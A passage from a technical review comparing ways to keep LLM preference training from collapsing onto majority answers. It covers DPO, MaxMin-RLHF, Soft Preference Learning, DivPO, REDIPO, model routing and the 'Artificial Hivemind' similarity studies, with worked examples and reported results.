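The researchers then trained separate DPO models on different groups' ratings, using seven base models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.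 The choice of raters had a consistent effect, but a small one compared with the 24.2-point reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. Because GPT-4o-mini judged the models, the study does not show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
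|---|---|
| Every rating | −24.2 points |
| The average rating of each response | −22.9 |
| The majority's rating | −15.8 |
| The first rater's rating | −14.6 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. This is weaker evidence for preserving minority views than it seems, because averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it also hides who disagreed with whom. Requiring full agreement did badly, perhaps because it discards most of the data. The benefit may come from using every rater's judgement of how toxic a response is, rather than from keeping opposing views separate.

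In the last experiment, the researchers trained models for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and raised emotional awareness by 8.4, compared with 2.0 and 2.9 for GRPO. DPO therefore changed average behaviour much more in this set-up, but these averages don't measure whether it served more people. The researchers also tested every model at temperature 0, where a model gives only its most likely answer, so they could not tell whether either method kept minority answers available.

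A more recent method keeps disagreement in the training label. Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, combine several annotators' judgements into a strength μ between 0 and 1, and minimise

−μ log σ(m) − (1 − μ) log σ(−m)

where m is the difference in implicit reward. This is just the average DPO loss on labels split in the proportion μ to 1 − μ, so the usual sharpening applies unless μ is exactly 0.5. On disputed pairs, their evaluation rewards predicted preferences close to 50–50, but a model can predict that people are nearly evenly split and still almost always write the same answer.

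### Compromise answers and conditional answers

The methods differ most when people want opposite things, as in the earlier min-max regret example, where 80% of people want tact and 20% want bluntness. Each group gives its favourite answer a reward of 2, the other group's favourite 0, and a compromise answer 1.5. The table shows each group's average reward, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Whole population |
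|---|---|---|---|
| Always tactful | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Always the third answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tactful or blunt at random, 80–20 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Tactful or blunt, to suit the user | 2 | 2 | 2 |

MaxMin-RLHF would choose the third answer, the compromise, because no other policy without information about the user serves the worse-off camp as well. This protects the minority, but the model no longer writes either camp's favourite answer. GDPO still produces both favourites in the right proportions, but if it draws a belief at random instead of matching it to the user, the minority does much worse than under the compromise.

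The methods also need different information about people:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Group robust DPO | The group of the person behind each pair | The user's group |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices came from the same annotator | Nothing |
| GDPO | The belief each answer expresses and how common it is | Nothing to reproduce the group's spread; the user's belief to serve that user |
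| A-IPO | Labelled intents | Only the prompt |
| GRPO | A reward for each answer | Nothing |

The information has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. In the example, a system that identifies the user's camp correctly with probability q earns an average reward of 2q, so it beats the compromise only if q is above 75%. It has to reach that level in both camps, because a system that assumed everyone wanted tact would be right 80% of the time but would give the minority no reward.

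A user's demographic group may be a weak guide to which answer that user would prefer. Among Ali and colleagues' participants, agreement about toxicity within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A few of the user's own choices might be a better guide.

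## Diversity from one retrained model or from different base models

A seeded ensemble of 28 models takes 28 training runs, all on the same preference pairs. Developers could instead retrain a single model to give more varied answers, or combine models that differ in their pretraining, which tends to matter more than the fine-tuning seed. Most studies of these alternatives count how many different answers a system gives, but that number is only loosely related to how many people's preferences the system covers.

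### Soft Preference Learning

The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = H(π, ρ) − H(π)

The entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The cross-entropy, H(π, ρ) = −Σ π(y) log ρ(y), is high when the policy often writes responses that are improbable under the reference model. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose for DPO's sharpening, gives each quantity its own strength and maximises

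average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, ρ)

Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a loss on preference pairs:

−log σ(α log(π(w)/π(l)) − β log(ρ(w)/ρ(l)))

This is the DPO loss when α = β. If a share p of people prefers y to the only alternative, the optimal policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/α) p^(1/α)

When α = 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability, the SPL policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Ordinary DPO with β = 1 does the same, but it keeps the reference model's full bias when those probabilities are unequal. If the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to give one answer than another, DPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds of that answer by 1,000, while SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 multiplies them by only about 2.

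The optimal SPL policy is the DPO policy with each response's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature for whole responses. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the minority's answer at β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities.

| α/β | 80–20 split | 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.0001% | 1.7% |
| 1.2 | 0.001% | 3.3% |
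| 2 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |

Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, so errors build up over a long answer. If a higher temperature increases the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one rises from 18% to 87%. In theory, SPL preserves the ranking of complete responses, so a garbled answer remains less likely than a good one.

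Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared SPL with DPO at sampling temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. SPL had the better trade-off in all nine plots, but when DPO also used sampling rules that exclude improbable tokens, SPL beat every version of it in only six. In two-sentence stories about a doctor, DPO kept reusing the same name and family relationship. At temperature 1.4 its stories varied more but sometimes broke down into fragments of code. SPL with α/β = 2 produced similarly varied stories that broke down much less.

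Greater variety also helped with difficult mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, SPL with α/β = 1.1 found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 54% for DPO at temperature 1.1 and 49% for standard DPO. Standard DPO was better on problems of medium difficulty, solving 9.0% on the first attempt compared with 5.8% for SPL. When both methods used min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard problems from a more advanced dataset.

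The experiment most relevant to people's opinions used the 60 statements of the Political Compass test. Each model wrote 32 responses to every statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated them from strong disagreement to strong agreement. SPL with α/β = 2 took more varied positions than standard DPO and stayed coherent. The researchers did not compare this spread with any population's opinions, so the result does not show proportional representation. Under the formula, a model at that setting would still give the answer preferred by a 20% minority only once in a thousand responses. Exact proportionality needs α/β = 10, but Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffered at high values, perhaps partly because the model also reproduces noise in the labels.

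### Diverse Preference Optimisation

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss alone and change the preference pairs. Their method, DivPO, builds a pair for each prompt in four steps:

1. Sample many responses from the model and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses near the top of the reward range in one pool and those near the bottom in another.
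3. Take the rarest response in the top pool as the chosen one.
4. Take the most ordinary response in the bottom pool as the rejected one.

Suppose the rewards for 100 replies about the dull novel run from 0 to 10. At a threshold of 30%, the top pool holds replies that score at least 7 and the bottom pool holds those that score at most 3. If most replies in the top pool recommend praising the characters and one recommends asking the friend what feedback she wants, the one about feedback becomes the chosen response. At a threshold of 0%, the method contrasts the best reply with the worst.

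DivPO can define a rare response as one with a low probability under the model, one with uncommon words, or one that another language model rates as unusual. None of these definitions depends on how many people want the response. Whether DivPO could promote the blunt answer depends on the reward model. A reward model that had learned an 80–20 split in favour of tact would score the blunt answer 1.39 points below a tactful one. If the best reply was tactful and the rewards covered a range of 6 points, a 30% threshold would admit replies within 1.8 points of the best to the top pool, including the blunt answer. With a range of 4 points, the cutoff would be 1.2 points and the blunt answer would be left out.

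Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, a single prompt asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. They generated 10,000 people and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24% for the starting model. When the model generated new training responses as it learned, the average was 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the percentage-point difference between the DPO and DivPO averages.

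In another task, the model listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO with a 30% threshold used 74.6% more unique words than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. DivPO also used 13.6% more unique words than the starting model and had a higher reward. The gains shrank when the starting model turned these lists into one-paragraph stories. Stories from DivPO's lists contained 15% more unique words than those from DPO's, and 6% more than those from the starting model's own lists.

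### REDIPO and the disagreement over DivPO

DivPO did much worse in a comparison by Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. Their own method, REDIPO, starts from the observation that a base model, before it learns to act as an assistant, gives more varied answers than the assistant (or "instruct") model made from it. For each prompt, REDIPO draws 16 responses from each of the two models. The instruct model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, and filters remove unsafe and poor ones. The distinctness of each remaining response r is

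D(r) = 1 − similarity to the closest other response

where the similarity compares numerical representations of meaning. REDIPO pairs responses with similar rewards, labels the more distinct one as chosen, keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in D, and trains the instruct model with ordinary DPO.

The main test was NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to the same prompt are functionally different. The table gives averages over 100 prompts.

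| Model | Base | Instruct | After DPO | After DivPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

Relative to the instruct models, REDIPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%.

These results conflict with the original DivPO results partly because the baselines differ. Lanchantin and colleagues' largest gains are relative to DPO, whereas these percentages are relative to the model before training. In Samuel and colleagues' experiment, DivPO also beat DPO on Llama, the one model that both papers used. It gave 35% more distinct answers, having prevented most of the loss that DPO caused. On the other two models, DivPO and DPO were practically equal.

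The tasks also differed. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested with the same prompt for people and the same template for story words. They counted unique words or attributes. Samuel and colleagues trained on 5,535 general prompts and tested on a separate benchmark that counts different answers. A model can learn to vary the names it gives for one prompt without learning to vary its ideas in general.

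The measure of rarity may matter even more. Samuel and colleagues implemented DivPO with the average log-probability per token, which in a long response can favour unusual phrasing of a common idea over a rare idea in plain words. Their DivPO pairs also contrasted high rewards with low ones, so the model could reduce its loss by learning about quality alone. On OLMo, pairing REDIPO's filtered responses at random gave only 5.76 distinct answers, barely more than the instruct model, while omitting the rewriting step gave 6.64. Most of the gain therefore came from how the pairs were chosen rather than from adding varied responses to the pool.

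REDIPO mostly preserved quality. Its models complied with harmful requests less often than the instruct models did, and scored within 0.7 percentage points of them on difficult user prompts. Llama's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%, though DPO and DivPO lowered it further. Each result comes from one training run.

REDIPO set a loose limit on reward differences, allowing the two responses in a pair to differ by up to 6 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 6-point gap would mean that 99.8% of people preferred one response. The reward model's scale may not match that formula, but REDIPO could plausibly restore answers that most people reject, because it would favour unusual answers regardless of how many people wanted them.

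### Reinforcement learning for variety

Other methods build variety into reinforcement learning. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) optimise quality and differences in meaning together in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that just adding a diversity bonus to the reward can fail. If GRPO compares answers in groups of two, both answers get the same bonus for the distance between them, so subtracting the group's average cancels it. On NoveltyBench, putting more weight on diversity made GRPO collapse faster, while a modified version, Team-GRPO, became more varied.

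*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) compares changing the training objective with using more compute on the old one. It trains one model to produce a set of answers that do well on different parts of the reward. On a question-answering task, the best of three answers scored 0.779 on average, compared with 0.741 for GRPO. Tripling the number of answers GRPO sampled in training raised its score to 0.763. A seeded ensemble also uses more compute on an unchanged objective, but uses it to train separate models.

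### Choosing among 18 models

Models from different developers differ in their pretraining data, design and later training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked whether combining them covers more answers than the best one alone. They tested 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. The prompt asked for as many valid answers as possible, and the researchers scored 50 answers per question with a measure they call diversity coverage:

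total quality of the distinct answers / highest possible total for the same number of answers

For example, suppose a model gives five answers, two of them repeats, and the maximum quality score for each answer is 10. If the three distinct answers score 8, 6 and 4, coverage is 18/50, or 36%. For questions with a known list of correct answers, the measure is the share of the list that the model produces. For open-ended questions, a reward model scores quality and a classifier determines whether two answers are equivalent.

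Liu and colleagues called a model dominant on a question if its coverage was at least 5% higher than any other model's. No model dominated any of the 23 simple questions, such as naming a country in North America. On NB-WildChat, a set of 1,000 prompts from real users, 30% had no dominant model, and more than five models each dominated at least 5% of the prompts. The table compares ways to obtain the 50 answers. NB-Curated is a smaller set of open-ended questions.

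| Source of the answers | Simple questions | NB-Curated | NB-WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 92.7% | 37.5% | 18.1% |
| The best model overall | 96.9% | 47.0% | 23.8% |
| The two best models overall, half each | 97.1% | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| The best model for each question | 97.9% | 59.6% | 33.0% |

Choosing a model at random was worse than always using the best one, so having different models was not enough. Choosing the best model for each question gave a large gain on open-ended prompts, but it required generating and scoring answers from all 18 models. It also used the same answers to choose the best model and to measure the gain, so some of the gain is probably luck, as with the best member of a seeded ensemble.

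A router that chooses before any model answers avoids this bias. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier for each model to predict whether that model would be the best for a question, using the model's internal representation of the question. On 200 held-out NB-WildChat prompts, the router reached 26.3% coverage, compared with 23.8% for the best single model, which is about a quarter of the possible gain from always choosing the best model for each question. Taking half the answers from each of the router's top two models raised coverage to 26.7%.

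The same router's small advantage on NB-Curated, 39.3% against 38.6%, was not statistically significant. A version that used one shared representation of the question scored 40.7% there. Routers also transferred poorly between prompt styles. One trained on lists of answers did worse than the best single model when the prompt asked for one answer at a time.

The best single model on NB-WildChat was an OLMo model with only 1 billion parameters. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. The best model for each question gave about 39, with an average quality of 4.5. A model can therefore score well on diversity coverage by producing many mediocre answers.

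### How alike different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about combining models. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 responses from each model to 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. Like REDIPO, the study compared numerical representations of the responses' meaning, where a similarity of 1 means identical.

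Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Responses to unrelated questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2. The 50 most similar responses to each question came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may add little real diversity if its members share similar training data and alignment.

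*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect, because two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers with clearly different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of the pairs did. The models' answers therefore exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, a much smaller gap than a comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

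The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one around rivers and one around weaving. In responses from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90%, weaving in only 3%, and a long tail of other images. Neither study compared the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers on three prompts, but did not use the responses as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People often compare time to a river, so its frequency in the models' answers might partly reflect human habit.

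### How both findings can hold

The two studies use different measures and prompts. Average similarity depends mostly on the common answers, while diversity coverage increases with each new one. If 90% of responses mention a river, most pairs will be similar even if the rest contain dozens of other metaphors. Jiang and colleagues collected separate responses to each question, which tends to bring out the answer a model gives most often, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for a list. Models that share the same most frequent answer can differ in how far down the list they produce good answers.

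Liu and colleagues' main gain also doesn't require models to have different ideas. It comes from choosing the model that gives the most good answers to each question, and all 18 models could be drawing on the same ideas. The gain from mixing models' answers is a better sign that they complement each other. With the best pair chosen for each question, two models reached 35.8% on the held-out prompts, compared with 33.0% for one. This gain is modest, and some of it may be luck because there are many more possible pairs than models. It fits with *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, in which pooling different models brought diminishing returns.

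If the most common answer is often the same across models from different developers, it will probably be the same even more often across models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

### Varied answers and varied people

Replies can vary in wording without serving people with different preferences. Ten replies about the dull novel might each recommend praising a different feature, such as its characters, setting or dialogue. They could count as ten distinct answers, yet none would suit a person who wants bluntness. Another system might give only two answers, one tactful and one blunt, and serve people who prefer either.

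Different measures of variety can give different results. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The responses spread out considerably in the numerical representation of meaning, and the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase was not statistically significant.

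The methods also rely on reward models to separate useful variety from bad answers, but reward models are least reliable where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which response was better, and the reward models' scores matched average human ratings less closely on the responses that divided people most. A filter built on such a model might discard an answer that a minority of people value, or keep one that nobody wants.

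The diversity router also chooses a model based only on the question, so two people who ask the same question get answers from the same model. Each may find something they like in a long enough list of answers, but they have to search for it, and Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse further down the list.

### What each option costs

The table compares the main options. The quality assessment for the seeded ensemble assumes that its members are about equally good.

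| Option | Preparation | Serving | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | One DPO-style training run | One model | Falls as α rises |
| DivPO | Up to 100 responses per prompt, reward scores and one DPO run | One model | Average reward 6% below DPO on story words at a 30% threshold |
| REDIPO | 32 responses per prompt, rewriting, filtering and one DPO run | One model | Mostly unchanged, with some loss in following instructions on Llama |
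| Router | 50 answers from each of 18 models to about 700 training questions, then small classifiers | Two to three times as long as the best single model | Average of 3.6 per answer, against 3.0 for the best single model |
| 28 seeded DPO models | 28 DPO runs | One base model and 28 LoRA adapters | Probably close to one DPO model |

REDIPO's training runs each took at most about five hours on one graphics processor. At that upper limit, 28 similar runs would take about 140 hours, not counting the time to generate and filter the data. The router uses existing models, but keeping all 18 available takes a lot of memory. They have about 280 billion parameters in total, which take up roughly 560 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The best router on NB-WildChat also requires every model to process each question before it can choose a model.

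Serving a seeded ensemble takes comparatively little computation if each user gets one answer, because the members share a base model and only one adapter has to run. This advantage disappears if every member generates an answer. Generating 28 answers from a single SPL or REDIPO model would take about as much computation as generating one from each of 28 members, and would need one training run instead of 28.
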